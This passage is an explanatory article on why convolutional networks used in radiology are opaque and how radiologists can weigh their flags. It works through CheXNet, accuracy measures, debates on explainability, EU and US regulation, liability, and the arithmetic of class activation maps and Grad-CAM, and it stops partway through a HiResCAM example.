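# The opacity of convolutional neural networks in radiology, and how radiologists weigh their outputs

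## How a convolutional network reads an image and why its reasons are hidden

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that turns an image into one or more scores by passing it through layers of small numerical filters. In radiology, the image may be a radiograph, a CT or MRI scan, or a mammogram, and each score stands for a finding such as pneumonia or a broken bone. Engineers design the layers, and an automatic training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the filters over many thousands of labelled images to bring the scores as close as possible to the labels. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized more than 1,600 AI-based medical devices (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*), and radiology accounts for more of them than any other field.

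A convolutional network produces a score with no explanation. A radiologist who thinks the score is wrong can look at the image again, but has no reasoning to examine. This is usually called opacity, meaning that the user cannot see why the network gave a particular result. The opacity is rather odd, because each step of the arithmetic is simple.

### From radiograph to flag

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, described a network for chest radiographs in enough detail to trace one image from input to output. CheXNet is old by the standards of the field, but Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023), in *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance*, still chose its 121-layer design as the state of the art for this task.

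The first step shrinks the image, which discards most of its detail. A digital radiograph is a grid of brightness values, and in one large public collection the grids average about 2500 by 3500 pixels, or nearly nine million numbers. CheXNet's software shrinks each image to 224 by 224, or 50,176 numbers, so each remaining number replaces roughly 170 originals. Wollek and colleagues attribute this practice to history and efficiency, since small images need less memory and train faster. When they trained the same design at several sizes, the chance that a random image with a lung nodule scored higher than a random image without one rose from 0.761 at 256 by 256 pixels to 0.803 at 1024 by 1024. For an enlarged heart, which fills much of the picture, the figure barely changed (0.906 and 0.908). *Deep learning classification of chest x-ray images* (2020) reports that a network that shrank a 2828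 by 2320 radiograph to 320 by 320 would probably miss nodules smaller than 10 by 10 original pixels, which shrink to about a single pixel. A network's output can therefore differ from a radiologist's reading because a nodule is barely present in the network's input.

After rescaling the brightness values, the program applies the filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, typically 3 by 3. The program lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds the nine products and writes the sum into a new grid, the feature map. Then it shifts the filter by one pixel and repeats. Here is a filter for vertical edges applied to a dark area crossed by a bright stripe:

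$$
\begin{bmatrix}20&20&20&90&90&20\\20&20&20&90&90&20\\20&20&20&90&90&20\\20&20&20&90&90&20\end{bmatrix}
*
\begin{bmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{bmatrix}
=
\begin{bmatrix}0&210&210&-210\\0&210&210&-210\end{bmatrix}
$$

In the top left corner all nine pixels equal 20, the negative and positive products cancel, and the sum is 0. One step to the right, the filter's right-hand column lies over the stripe, and the sum is 3 × 90 − 3 × 20 = 210. At the stripe's far edge the sum is negative. In the notation of *Prospects and challenges of deep learning in gynecologic malignancies*, with image $I$ and filter $K$ of height $k_h$ and width $k_w$, the operation is

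$$(I*K)(i,j)=\sum_{m=0}^{k_h-1}\sum_{n=0}^{k_w-1} I(i+m,\,j+n)\,K(m,n).$$

*Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018), a primer for radiologists, describes two further operations that usually follow. The first replaces every negative number with zero, so this filter marks only edges running from dark to bright. The second, pooling, keeps a summary of each small block, often its largest value. Pooling the example in two-by-two blocks leaves two numbers, both 210, which show that there was an edge and roughly where it was.

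CheXNet repeats this on a larger scale, using the design from *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016). It begins with 64 filters of 7 by 7. Later filters work on the feature maps of earlier layers, so they pick up combinations of edges, then combinations of those combinations. The grid shrinks from 224 values a side to 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7. By then there are 1,024 feature maps, and the program averages each into a single number $a_k$, which reduces the radiograph to a list of 1,024 numbers.

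For each finding $c$ the network holds one final weight per number, $w_{c,k}$, and a constant $b_c$. It multiplies, adds, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$z_c=b_c+\sum_{k=1}^{1024}w_{c,k}\,a_k,\qquad p_c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_c}}.$$

The result $p_c$ is the score. The full version of CheXNet produces fourteen scores, one for each finding, such as atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) or pneumothorax (air around the lung). A product then compares each score with a preset threshold and flags the finding as present if the score passes it.

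How the developers trained a network determines whether its score can be read as a probability. In a first version of CheXNet, which detected only pneumonia, Rajpurkar and colleagues gave errors on positive images extra weight in proportion to the rarity of those images. Their formula implies that an ideally trained network would give 0.5 to any image whose chance of pneumonia equals the average in the training data, and just over 1 per cent of the images in that collection carry the pneumonia label. The fourteen-finding version had no such weighting, so a 0.5 from it ought to mean an even chance, but a user who sees only the score cannot tell which meaning applies.

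### How developers measure accuracy

Suppose a network reads 1,000 radiographs, 100 of them from patients with pneumonia, and flags 80 of those 100 along with 90 of the other 900. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flags, is 80 per cent. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged, is 90 per cent. Raising the threshold for flagging a radiograph removes some false flags but makes the network miss more disease, and lowering it does the reverse.

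The chance that a given flag is right depends on how common the disease is, as well as on sensitivity and specificity. In this example, 80 of 170 flags are correct. If only 10 patients in 1,000 had pneumonia, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 8 correct flags and 99 false ones. To weigh a flag, a radiologist therefore needs some idea of how common the disease is among the patients at hand.

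Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on a threshold, and most use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Wollek and colleagues measured it for nodules, and CheXNet reached 0.768 for pneumonia and 0.937 for emphysema. Because the AUROC describes only ranking across a whole test set, it does not show where to put the threshold, and a network can rank well while its scores are much too high or too low.

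The choice of test patients matters as much as the measure. Developers usually split their images into a training set, a validation set for choosing among versions, and a test set that they hold back until the end. Rajpurkar and colleagues made sure that no patient appeared in more than one set, but all three sets came from the same collection and so shared its scanners and labelling habits. External validation means testing the network on patients from a hospital whose images were not used in training. Gallée, Kniesel and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, cite a pneumonia network from Mount Sinai hospital that did significantly worse elsewhere because it had relied on traces of the imaging equipment, a problem that its results at Mount Sinai had not revealed. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) notes that such metrics assess outcomes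 without examining the reasoning behind them.

### Why millions of weights are not a reason

Nothing in this calculation is hidden from someone who has the file. In *On the Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, Reyes, Meier and colleagues (2020) grant that a person could in theory follow every computation in a deep network, though not in practice. They contrast such a network with a small model that predicts cancer from smoking, age and family history. The small model has one weight for each factor, so a doctor can look at the weight on smoking and judge whether it makes sense.

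Size is part of the difference, since a network has millions of weights, and Reyes and colleagues note that even a simple weighted sum is hard to understand when it has thousands of terms. CheXNet's last step is a weighted sum of 1,024 terms, and one could sort them for a given patient and find, for example, that the 417th feature map raised the pneumonia score most. But that map has no name, because it is whatever pattern 120 layers of earlier filters produce. Gallée and colleagues show this with pictures of the filters in a network that tells a hundred animals apart. In the first layer one can make out filters for lines, circles and colours, but in a deeper layer no one can name what the filters do.

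Training explains why the names are missing. For each weight $w$ the procedure computes how the total error $L$ would change if $w$ changed slightly, and moves $w$ a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

$$w := w-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. A weight ends up at −0.03 because, given all the other weights at the time, that value helped to reduce errors over the training images. Nobody chose it to represent anything about pneumonia. It is also the same for every patient, whereas a reason has to concern this one.

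A radiologist might instead justify a diagnosis by pointing to consolidation (airless, fluid-filled lung) in the right lower lobe that was absent on last month's radiograph, in a patient with a fever and a cough. A colleague can check each part separately by looking for the named sign in the stated place, finding the earlier image in the archive and reading the history in the notes. Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues, who work mainly with children, hold in *The augmented radiologist* (2021) that a radiologist must take earlier studies, history and clinical signs into account before diagnosing disease. CheXNet had none of these, nor a side view of the chest. When Rajpurkar and colleagues compared it with four radiologists, they withheld the same information from the radiologists and acknowledged that this probably made both sides look worse than they would in practice.

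Radiologists can give reasons for their readings and still be wrong or disagree with one another. In that comparison, each reader's pneumonia labels served as the answer key for the others, and agreement was measured by the F1 score, where 1 is perfect. The four radiologists averaged between 0.36 and 0.44, and the network averaged 0.435. Their reasons do give others something to dispute. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* illustrates this with an imaginary pathology report that reads only "Malignant, confidence: 94%". Few clinicians would accept that from a pathologist, however good the pathologist's record.

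### Secrecy, complexity and the moment of reading

Writers on opacity use the word for at least three different obstacles, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Trade secrecy is the simplest reason a network's workings are hidden. A company may decline to publish its network's weights, training data or thresholds, and Reyes and colleagues note that commercial products often limit access to their internals. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats this secrecy as a policy choice that ordinary law could reverse by requiring disclosure or giving auditors access. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls this kind of opacity "shallow" because someone in power could lift it.

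Full disclosure would not remove the opacity caused by technical complexity. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) observes that even a system's creators, who have the code, the data and the trained weights, may be unable to understand how these combine into a decision. A hospital with access to the weights of its chest X-ray software could examine the 417th feature map but still would not know what it represents.

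The third obstacle is the user's limited knowledge of the system. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything relevant about it. On this account, no network is opaque in itself. A radiologist on a night shift may not know how the training weighted rare cases or why the threshold sits where it does, although the developer knows both and the facts are neither secret nor hard to grasp. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, give the example of a clinician who has access to documentation in principle but no realistic chance of reading it during acute care. Their main concern is software updates. After an update, the same radiograph may get a different score, and a radiologist who has learned over months when to trust the product may be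 relying on habits that fit the old version. Their argument is conceptual, though a field study in hospitals has also treated opacity as something that arises in use.

Of the three, complexity is the one researchers have mostly tried to solve with technical explanations. The user's position gets less attention but arguably matters more on a busy list, where even a good explanation takes time to read.

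### Radiology tools in 2026

Many AI products in radiology do not diagnose anything. The CT software in Imaging Technology News' *Subtle Medical Gets FDA Clearance for CT Image Enhancement Software* (2026) reduces noise in the image and leaves the reading to the radiologist. Others measure or predict. In October, Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) covered software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT, and brain MRI software that may help predict which patients with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease. Diagnostic Imaging's late-November roundup included a tool that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer up to five years ahead. Such predictions are even harder to dispute because the radiologist has no visible lesion to compare them with.

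Developers now also use transformers alongside convolutional networks. A transformer divides an image into patches and computes how strongly each patch bears on every other. Some products build on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of data and then adapted to particular tasks. DeepHealth's chest X-ray product, described in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), uses a foundation model to detect and locate suspected abnormalities. According to the company statement *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the FDA has given this designation, which is not a clearance, to software that drafts radiology reports. A drafted report may contain sentences that resemble a radiologist's reasons, but the software also uses learned weights to produce those sentences, and they do not necessarily describe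 the calculation behind the finding.

Radiologists cannot judge how much weight a result deserves from the device's authorization alone. Most devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which Mesko describes as a streamlined process for products similar to existing ones. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the devices authorized by December 2025 to registered prospective trials.

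A typical diagnostic product shows a label such as "pneumonia", often a percentage, and often a heatmap, which is a coloured overlay marking the regions that an explanation method identifies as most important to the score. A warm-coloured patch over the right lower lung gives the radiologist a place to check but does not show what in that patch raised the score.

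## Arguments and laws on whether radiologists need an explanation

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow on a chest radiograph and puts the chance of pneumonia at 20 per cent. A tool with 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity then flags pneumonia. How much should the radiologist change the estimate?

If the 20 per cent estimate is right, 200 of every 1,000 patients whose radiographs look this suspicious to this reader have pneumonia, and the tool flags 180 of them. If the tool's errors are unrelated to the reader's impression, it also flags a tenth of the 800 patients without pneumonia, or 80. Of the 260 flagged patients, 180 have pneumonia, which is 69 per cent.

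But the kind of shadow that worries the reader, such as a vessel crossing a rib, may also mislead the network. If the tool flags half of the healthy patients in this group, it produces 400 false flags, and the chance of pneumonia after a flag is 180 in 580, or 31 per cent. With $f$ for the share of healthy patients in the group whom the tool flags, the calculation is

$$P(\text{pneumonia}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.9\times 0.2}{0.9\times 0.2+f\times 0.8}.$$

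At $f=0.9$ the tool flags sick and healthy patients in the group equally often, and the estimate stays at 20 per cent.

The published specificity does not reveal $f$. In a test set of 1,000 healthy patients, 100 might look suspicious to a reader. If a tool wrongly flags 50 of those 100 and 50 of the other 900, it has 100 false flags in all, and its specificity is 90 per cent, which matches the published figure. A radiologist who sees only the flag cannot tell whether 69 or 31 per cent is closer to the truth.

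The difference between the two figures does not always affect the decision. A radiologist who would recommend a CT scan at any probability above 25 per cent will recommend it with either figure. But if the decision depends on whether pneumonia is more likely than not, the two figures lead to opposite conclusions.

To narrow the range, researchers could measure $f$ by running the tool on healthy patients whose radiographs had worried a reader. Alternatively, the radiologist could find out what triggered this particular flag. The flag deserves little weight if the vessel triggered it, but a good deal if the trigger was fluid at the base of the lung that the reader had overlooked. Much of the dispute about explanations is over which of these approaches medicine should rely on.

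### Retracing a result

Sorantin and colleagues argue that radiologists need the technical means to retrace, understand and interpret, on demand, how a tool obtained its result in an individual case. They cite responsibility, because for legal reasons a human stays in control of the decision even when AI supports it. They also argue that radiologists have a conceptual understanding of disease that, in their view in 2021, no AI had.

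They also set a standard for the explanation itself, which they call "causability", modelled on "usability". It is the measurable extent to which an explanation gives a person a specified level of causal understanding. It depends on the user as well as the method, so the same heatmap could have more of it for a chest specialist than for a first-year resident. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, write that such understanding would let a clinician compare the output with medical knowledge and ask counterfactual questions. For example, a clinician could ask whether the tool would still have flagged a radiograph without a particular shadow, which a heatmap marking the shadow does not show.

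"Causal understanding" is ambiguous, though. An explanation of the score covers what made the network produce it, whereas a diagnosis covers what caused the shadow. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* notes that explanation methods can give information about a single prediction without establishing any biological mechanism. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians might mistake an accidental association in the training data for a cause. So even with a tool that has high causability, the radiologist would still have to work out what the shadow is, which is arguably the radiologist's job.

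The argument from responsibility is weaker than it seems, because radiologists already sign reports that depend on processes they cannot retrace, such as the software that reconstructs a CT image from raw measurements. They accept the image because other people have tested the scanner. If testing is enough there, those who think radiologists need an explanation have to say why it is not enough for a network that flags pneumonia. One answer is that the radiologist still interprets a reconstructed image, whereas a flag is itself an interpretation and can conflict with the radiologist's own.

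### Reliability without reasons

The philosopher Alex John London thinks that testing matters most. *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes a passage in which London compares opaque machine learning with ordinary medicine, where causal knowledge is often fragmentary and "uncertainty is the rule rather than the exception". Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. London concludes that patients suffer when people value explanations of how an intervention works above careful tests of whether it works. Durán and Jongsma defend a related view that a method's proven reliability can justify a doctor in relying on its results.

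Some writers add that clinicians do not want the explanations. *To explain or not to explain?* reports the argument that health professionals care more about using information from a trustworthy source than about fully understanding how the source produced it. An author quoted in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* says that clinicians need some transparency about the technology, but can do without a detailed account of each recommendation if they are satisfied that the tool is accurate and reliable.

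Several critics have replied to London. Mattioli and Pelillo report that Christian Herzog thinks trust requires justification, transparency and accountability as well as accuracy. Florian Boge and Axel Mosig want medical explanations to meet scientific standards by being testable and tied to causal hypotheses. According to *Putting explainable AI in context*, Grote and Berens object that machine learning detects correlation but not causation, so uninterpretable tools are dangerous and could erode patients' trust in their doctors.

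The objection about correlation is strongest when a tool recommends treatment, because acting on something that accompanies a disease may not affect the disease. A diagnostic flag only needs to correlate reliably with pneumonia among the patients at hand, though the correlation may fail elsewhere, as it did for the pneumonia network from Mount Sinai. Mattioli and Pelillo accept that scoring the importance of each input may be enough to communicate a risk, but they ask for a counterfactual or mechanistic explanation when a doctor must justify an intervention.

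London's comparison with drugs has a more serious problem. A drug trial measures what happens to the patients who take the drug, but a standard test of a network measures how well the network performs alone. In practice, its output goes to a radiologist who already has an opinion, and as the pneumonia example shows, accuracy alone does not determine what a flag adds to that opinion. A trial that compares radiologists working with and without the tool is more informative, because its results include the effect of any errors the radiologists and the tool share. Some breast-screening trials have made this comparison. A department with such results could adopt a rule for handling flags without knowing why any particular flag appeared.

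Even a trial gives only an average result for the hospitals and software version tested, and the flags may be nearly worthless for some group of patients. Lunde's count of registered trials suggests that most products also lack such evidence. London's argument is a good guide to the evidence manufacturers ought to provide, but it gives a radiologist little reason to trust a product without that evidence.

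Writers mostly make claims about trust without evidence. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects several of their statements. One author asks how patients could entrust their lives to decisions with impenetrable pathways, another says that patients trust a technology if their doctor recommends it, and a third replies that trust does not transfer so easily. Some evidence about doctors comes from Verma, Mlynar and colleagues (2023), who interviewed seven medical-imaging experts for *Rethinking the Role of AI with Physicians in Oncology*. They found that the experts' trust depended less on a general acceptance of AI than on experience of contesting it, which in clinical work meant personally supervising its results and processes. Seven interviews are too few to show how common this is. Still, the finding suggests a middle course,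 since a radiologist who compares a tool's past flags with later scans learns something about $f$ without any explanation.

### Interpretable models and false reassurance

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining opaque models at all and would have developers build interpretable ones instead, at least for serious decisions. *Putting explainable AI in context* summarizes her as arguing that an interpretable model can in principle replace any inexplicable one. The calculation itself would then explain the result, without the need for a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact for a network not designed to give reasons, and which might misdescribe the calculation.

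London answers that interpretable models often take far longer to train, and also expects a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. Mattioli and Pelillo, however, cite recent work in which interpretable or causal models performed as well as the best opaque models and exposed hidden flaws in the opaque models. How far this holds for radiology depends on the particular designs. Rudin's claim is about what is possible in principle, but a hospital has to choose among existing products, and *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes that many of these are complex opaque models. It advises preferring an interpretable model where one with comparable performance is available.

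Comparable performance may be too strict a condition, because a less accurate tool can be more useful to a radiologist in doubt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an interpretable tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of only 85 per cent, but identifies the signs behind each flag clearly enough for the radiologist to dismiss flags caused by a crossing vessel. If false flags remain for 15 per cent of the healthy patients in the suspicious group, and the radiologist dismisses no correct flags, a remaining flag raises the chance of pneumonia from 20 to 59 per cent. An opaque tool with 90 per cent accuracy that tends to make the same errors as the radiologist raises it only to 31 per cent.

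Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam share Rudin's distrust of post hoc explanations but favor rigorous validation as the remedy. They argue that present methods give false reassurance about individual patients. In the pneumonia example, this could happen when the tool flags the radiograph and its heatmap highlights the shadow that had already worried the radiologist. The match would be strong evidence of disease if the tool's errors were independent of the radiologist's, because a false flag would then usually point somewhere else. But if the same shadows mislead both, the heatmap would highlight that spot whether or not the patient had pneumonia, so the match would leave the radiologist's original uncertainty unresolved while probably making them feel more confident.

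Other writers have reached similar conclusions. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* argues that post hoc methods are unstable, inconsistent with one another and only loosely faithful to the model's logic, so they risk adding further uncertainty. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognize. Tests of heatmaps have given some support to the criticism that post hoc methods don't faithfully reflect the model's logic.

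*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* defends post hoc methods by stressing their value for auditing. A developer who reviews heatmaps for several hundred images and finds many of them centred on a hospital's marker in the corner has learned something important about the network, even if some of the heatmaps are poor. A radiologist with one patient and one heatmap cannot average out the poor ones. Ghassemi and colleagues criticise using heatmaps to interpret individual cases, and the auditing argument does not address that criticism.

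### What EU law requires

Sorantin and colleagues wrote that growing legal demands, particularly in the European Union, made it mandatory to be able to explain why a tool had reached a result. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does not require that much, and its main duties for medical devices do not apply yet.

Those duties apply to "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by a law listed in the Act's Annex I, and if an outside body must assess the product. Annex I includes the EU's Medical Device Regulation, and the vast majority of AI-enabled medical devices, including diagnostic imaging software, need such an assessment. Most radiology networks will therefore count as high-risk. The exceptions are a narrow group of devices that manufacturers may certify themselves.

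*Article 13*, as published by the European Commission, requires manufacturers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its "deployers", here the hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the tool's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. When appropriate, they must also give its performance for specific groups of people. The instructions must describe the system's capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable". This seems to require a manufacturer to describe an explanation feature if the tool has one, but not to supply a heatmap or any other explanation of a single result.

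A manufacturer might thus report 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity and still leave the radiologist unable to choose between 31 and 69 per cent. If the manufacturer knew that the tool did badly on healthy patients whose radiographs look suspicious, the duty to disclose circumstances affecting accuracy would arguably cover this weakness. But Article 13 does not mention errors that a tool shares with its users, and a manufacturer that has never measured them may have nothing to disclose.

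*Article 14*, in the Commission's edition, requires the manufacturer to provide the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output in any particular case. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. For correct interpretation, the Article refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available", so it again relies on whatever tools already exist. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, so it does not require double reading in radiology.

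The Act includes a right to an explanation, but it hardly applies to medical imaging. Under *Article 86*, in the same edition, a person can demand an explanation from the deployer after a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers particular uses of AI. Medical devices are classed as high-risk through Annex I instead, and *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* concludes that the right does not apply to them. There may be a narrow exception, because Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients. Even then, the right would belong to the patient rather than the radiologist, and it would cover only the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A hospital could probably comply without describing feature maps. The same review also finds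 no general right to a technical explanation in EU data protection law.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment left alone the starting date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives for the right to an explanation. The dates that matter for radiology are now these:

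| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Duties on staff's AI literacy begin (reworded in July 2026) |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 86 begins to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which high-risk duties it will limit where product law already gives equal protection |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties, including Articles 13 and 14, begin for AI in medical devices |
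| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

At present, the Act requires little of a hospital that uses a chest X-ray network beyond taking measures to support its staff's AI literacy, and the amended text does not oblige the hospital to guarantee any particular level of literacy. The Medical Device Regulation still governs the product itself.

Many tools may be exempt from Articles 13 and 14 even after August 2028. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model in the EU before then can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. The exemption may not last long for software, since a manufacturer that substantially redesigns its network would lose it. The separate 2030 deadline for public authorities might extend the duties to tools made for public hospitals.

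The Commission may also limit the duties themselves, including those in Articles 13 and 14, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. Taylor Wessing reports that industry associations lobbied for handling AI requirements through device law alone, and that Parliament had proposed moving medical devices to a part of Annex I where few of the Act's provisions apply directly. The final amendment moved machinery there but not medical devices.

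The argument has since shifted to a revision of the device laws that the Commission proposed in December 2025. The revision would apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2026) opposes this and asks lawmakers to keep the current rules, including those on transparency, and to help manufacturers with guidance instead. According to the Council of the EU, Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, so radiologists cannot yet be sure what manufacturers will have to provide them in 2028.

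### US rules

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from FDA oversight. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendation, which gives developers of some text-based tools a reason to show how their tools reach recommendations. But the exclusion does not cover software that acquires, processes or analyses medical images, and the FDA's guidance on decision support follows the statute on this point. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* points out that an imaging tool therefore stays under FDA oversight even if its outputs can be explained.

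The FDA's guidance on transparency for such tools is not binding, although according to the same review it will probably shape what manufacturers submit. In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator published ten principles of good machine learning practice. These encourage developers to tell users how a model performs in different subgroups, what data they trained it on and how they monitor it after release. In June 2024 the three regulators added principles on transparency, which recommend communicating a device's intended use, performance and limitations and, where appropriate, information about the model or its algorithmic approach. Like Article 13, the principles concern what a user should know about the tool in general, so a manufacturer could follow all of them and still sell a product that gives no reason for any individual flag.

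### Who is liable

Article 14 lets a radiologist overrule a tool but does not specify who pays if that decision was wrong. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, radiologists remain professionally accountable for their own judgments, but legal liability may be shared among clinicians, hospitals, manufacturers and others, depending on the country and the circumstances. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* describes the division of responsibility as not fully resolved. A radiologist who always follows the tool, or always ignores it, may still face a claim.

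In many countries a negligence claim against a doctor depends on whether the doctor acted as a competent colleague would have and, if not, whether that caused harm. Suppose the radiologist in the pneumonia example dismisses the flag and the patient turns out to have pneumonia. The flag may well be on record, and the patient's lawyer will ask why the radiologist disregarded it. The radiologist could give a good answer by citing findings on the image, for instance that the shadow was already there a year ago, or hospital figures showing that the tool is often wrong about shadows of this kind. Without either, the radiologist has to defend dismissing a correct flag and cannot point to an error in the tool's reasoning.

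If a radiologist follows a false flag and needless treatment harms the patient, the flag is a weak defence when the product leaves the diagnosis to the radiologist. The hospital might share the blame if it used the tool outside its intended purpose or failed to train its staff. The manufacturer might share it if the tool was defective or the instructions left out a known weakness, although opacity makes a defect hard for a patient to prove. The EU's 2024 product liability directive treats software as a product, so an injured patient need not show that the manufacturer was careless. It also lets a court presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. As adopted, the directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

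## How heatmaps are computed

A heatmap is often the only explanation a radiologist sees beside a flag. The information it adds to the flag depends on how its colours are computed, and for the most common kinds of heatmap the arithmetic is short enough to do on paper. Most of these methods explain the raw score $z_c$, the weighted total before the network converts it to a value between 0 and 1.

### Class activation mapping

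When CheXNet averages each of its 1,024 feature maps before the final weighted sum, it discards all information about position. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, recovered the positions by applying the weights to the feature maps themselves, before any averaging. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, the class activation map for finding $c$ is

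$$M_c(i,j)=\sum_k w_{c,k}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

For pneumonia, the software multiplies every cell of each 7-by-7 feature map by that map's pneumonia weight and adds the 1,024 results cell by cell. This leaves one 7-by-7 grid. Since the order of addition makes no difference, the mean of the grid over its $Z$ cells (here 49) is the raw score without its constant:

$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}M_c(i,j)=\sum_k w_{c,k}\,a_k=z_c-b_c.$$

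Take a tiny network with two feature maps, final weights of 1 and −0.5, and no constant:

$$A^1=\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix}.$$

The averages are 1 and 0.5, so the raw score is 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The class activation map is

$$M=1\cdot A^1-0.5\cdot A^2=\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&-1\end{bmatrix},$$

and its mean is (4 − 1)/4, which is also 0.75. The top left cell raised the score and the bottom right cell lowered it.

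The map takes almost no extra computation, because the network has already computed the feature maps to produce the score. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, obtained the maps for all fourteen findings from one forward pass (one run of the network from image to scores). However, the method works only on networks that end in this average followed by a single weighted sum. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the final layers of several well-known networks and retrain the networks, which in most cases made classification 1 to 2 per cent worse.

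### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by using gradients in place of the final weights. The gradient for a cell is the rate at which the raw score changes when that cell's value changes. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps, and sets every negative cell to zero:

$$\alpha_{c,k}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L_c(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_{c,k}A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

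This takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, which is the gradient calculation that training also uses.

In the tiny network, adding 1 to any cell of the first feature map raises that map's average by a quarter, and so raises the score by 0.25. For the second map the change is −0.125. These are the two weights, and before clipping they give

$$0.25\,A^1-0.125\,A^2=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&-0.25\end{bmatrix}=\tfrac14 M.$$

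This is the class activation map divided by 4. Clipping then removes the −0.25 and leaves a single positive cell.

The same holds for any network that ends in an average and a weighted sum. Each cell has weight $1/Z$ in its map's average, so every gradient in map $k$ equals $w_{c,k}/Z$, and so does their mean. The unclipped Grad-CAM map is therefore $M_c/Z$, and the factor $1/Z$ disappears when the software rescales the map for display. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight radiographs. Grad-CAM's output, multiplied by the number of cells, differed from the clipped class activation map by at most 0.000015, on maps that peaked at 31.25.

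Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative cells because in a photograph they probably belong to another object. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the cells that lower the cat's score tend to lie on the dog. That reasoning applies poorly to a chest radiograph, where the network scores each finding separately and a patient may have several. A negative cell on a pneumonia map could mark something that lowered the pneumonia score, which a radiologist weighing the flag would want to see. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version with the gradients reversed, which shows the regions that lower a finding's score.

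For networks with other final layers, Grad-CAM has a more serious problem. Some designs skip the averaging and give every cell its own weight. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, showed that Grad-CAM can then highlight places the network did not use. Suppose there is one feature map, with these values and weights:

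$$A=\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\1&2\end{bmatrix}.$$

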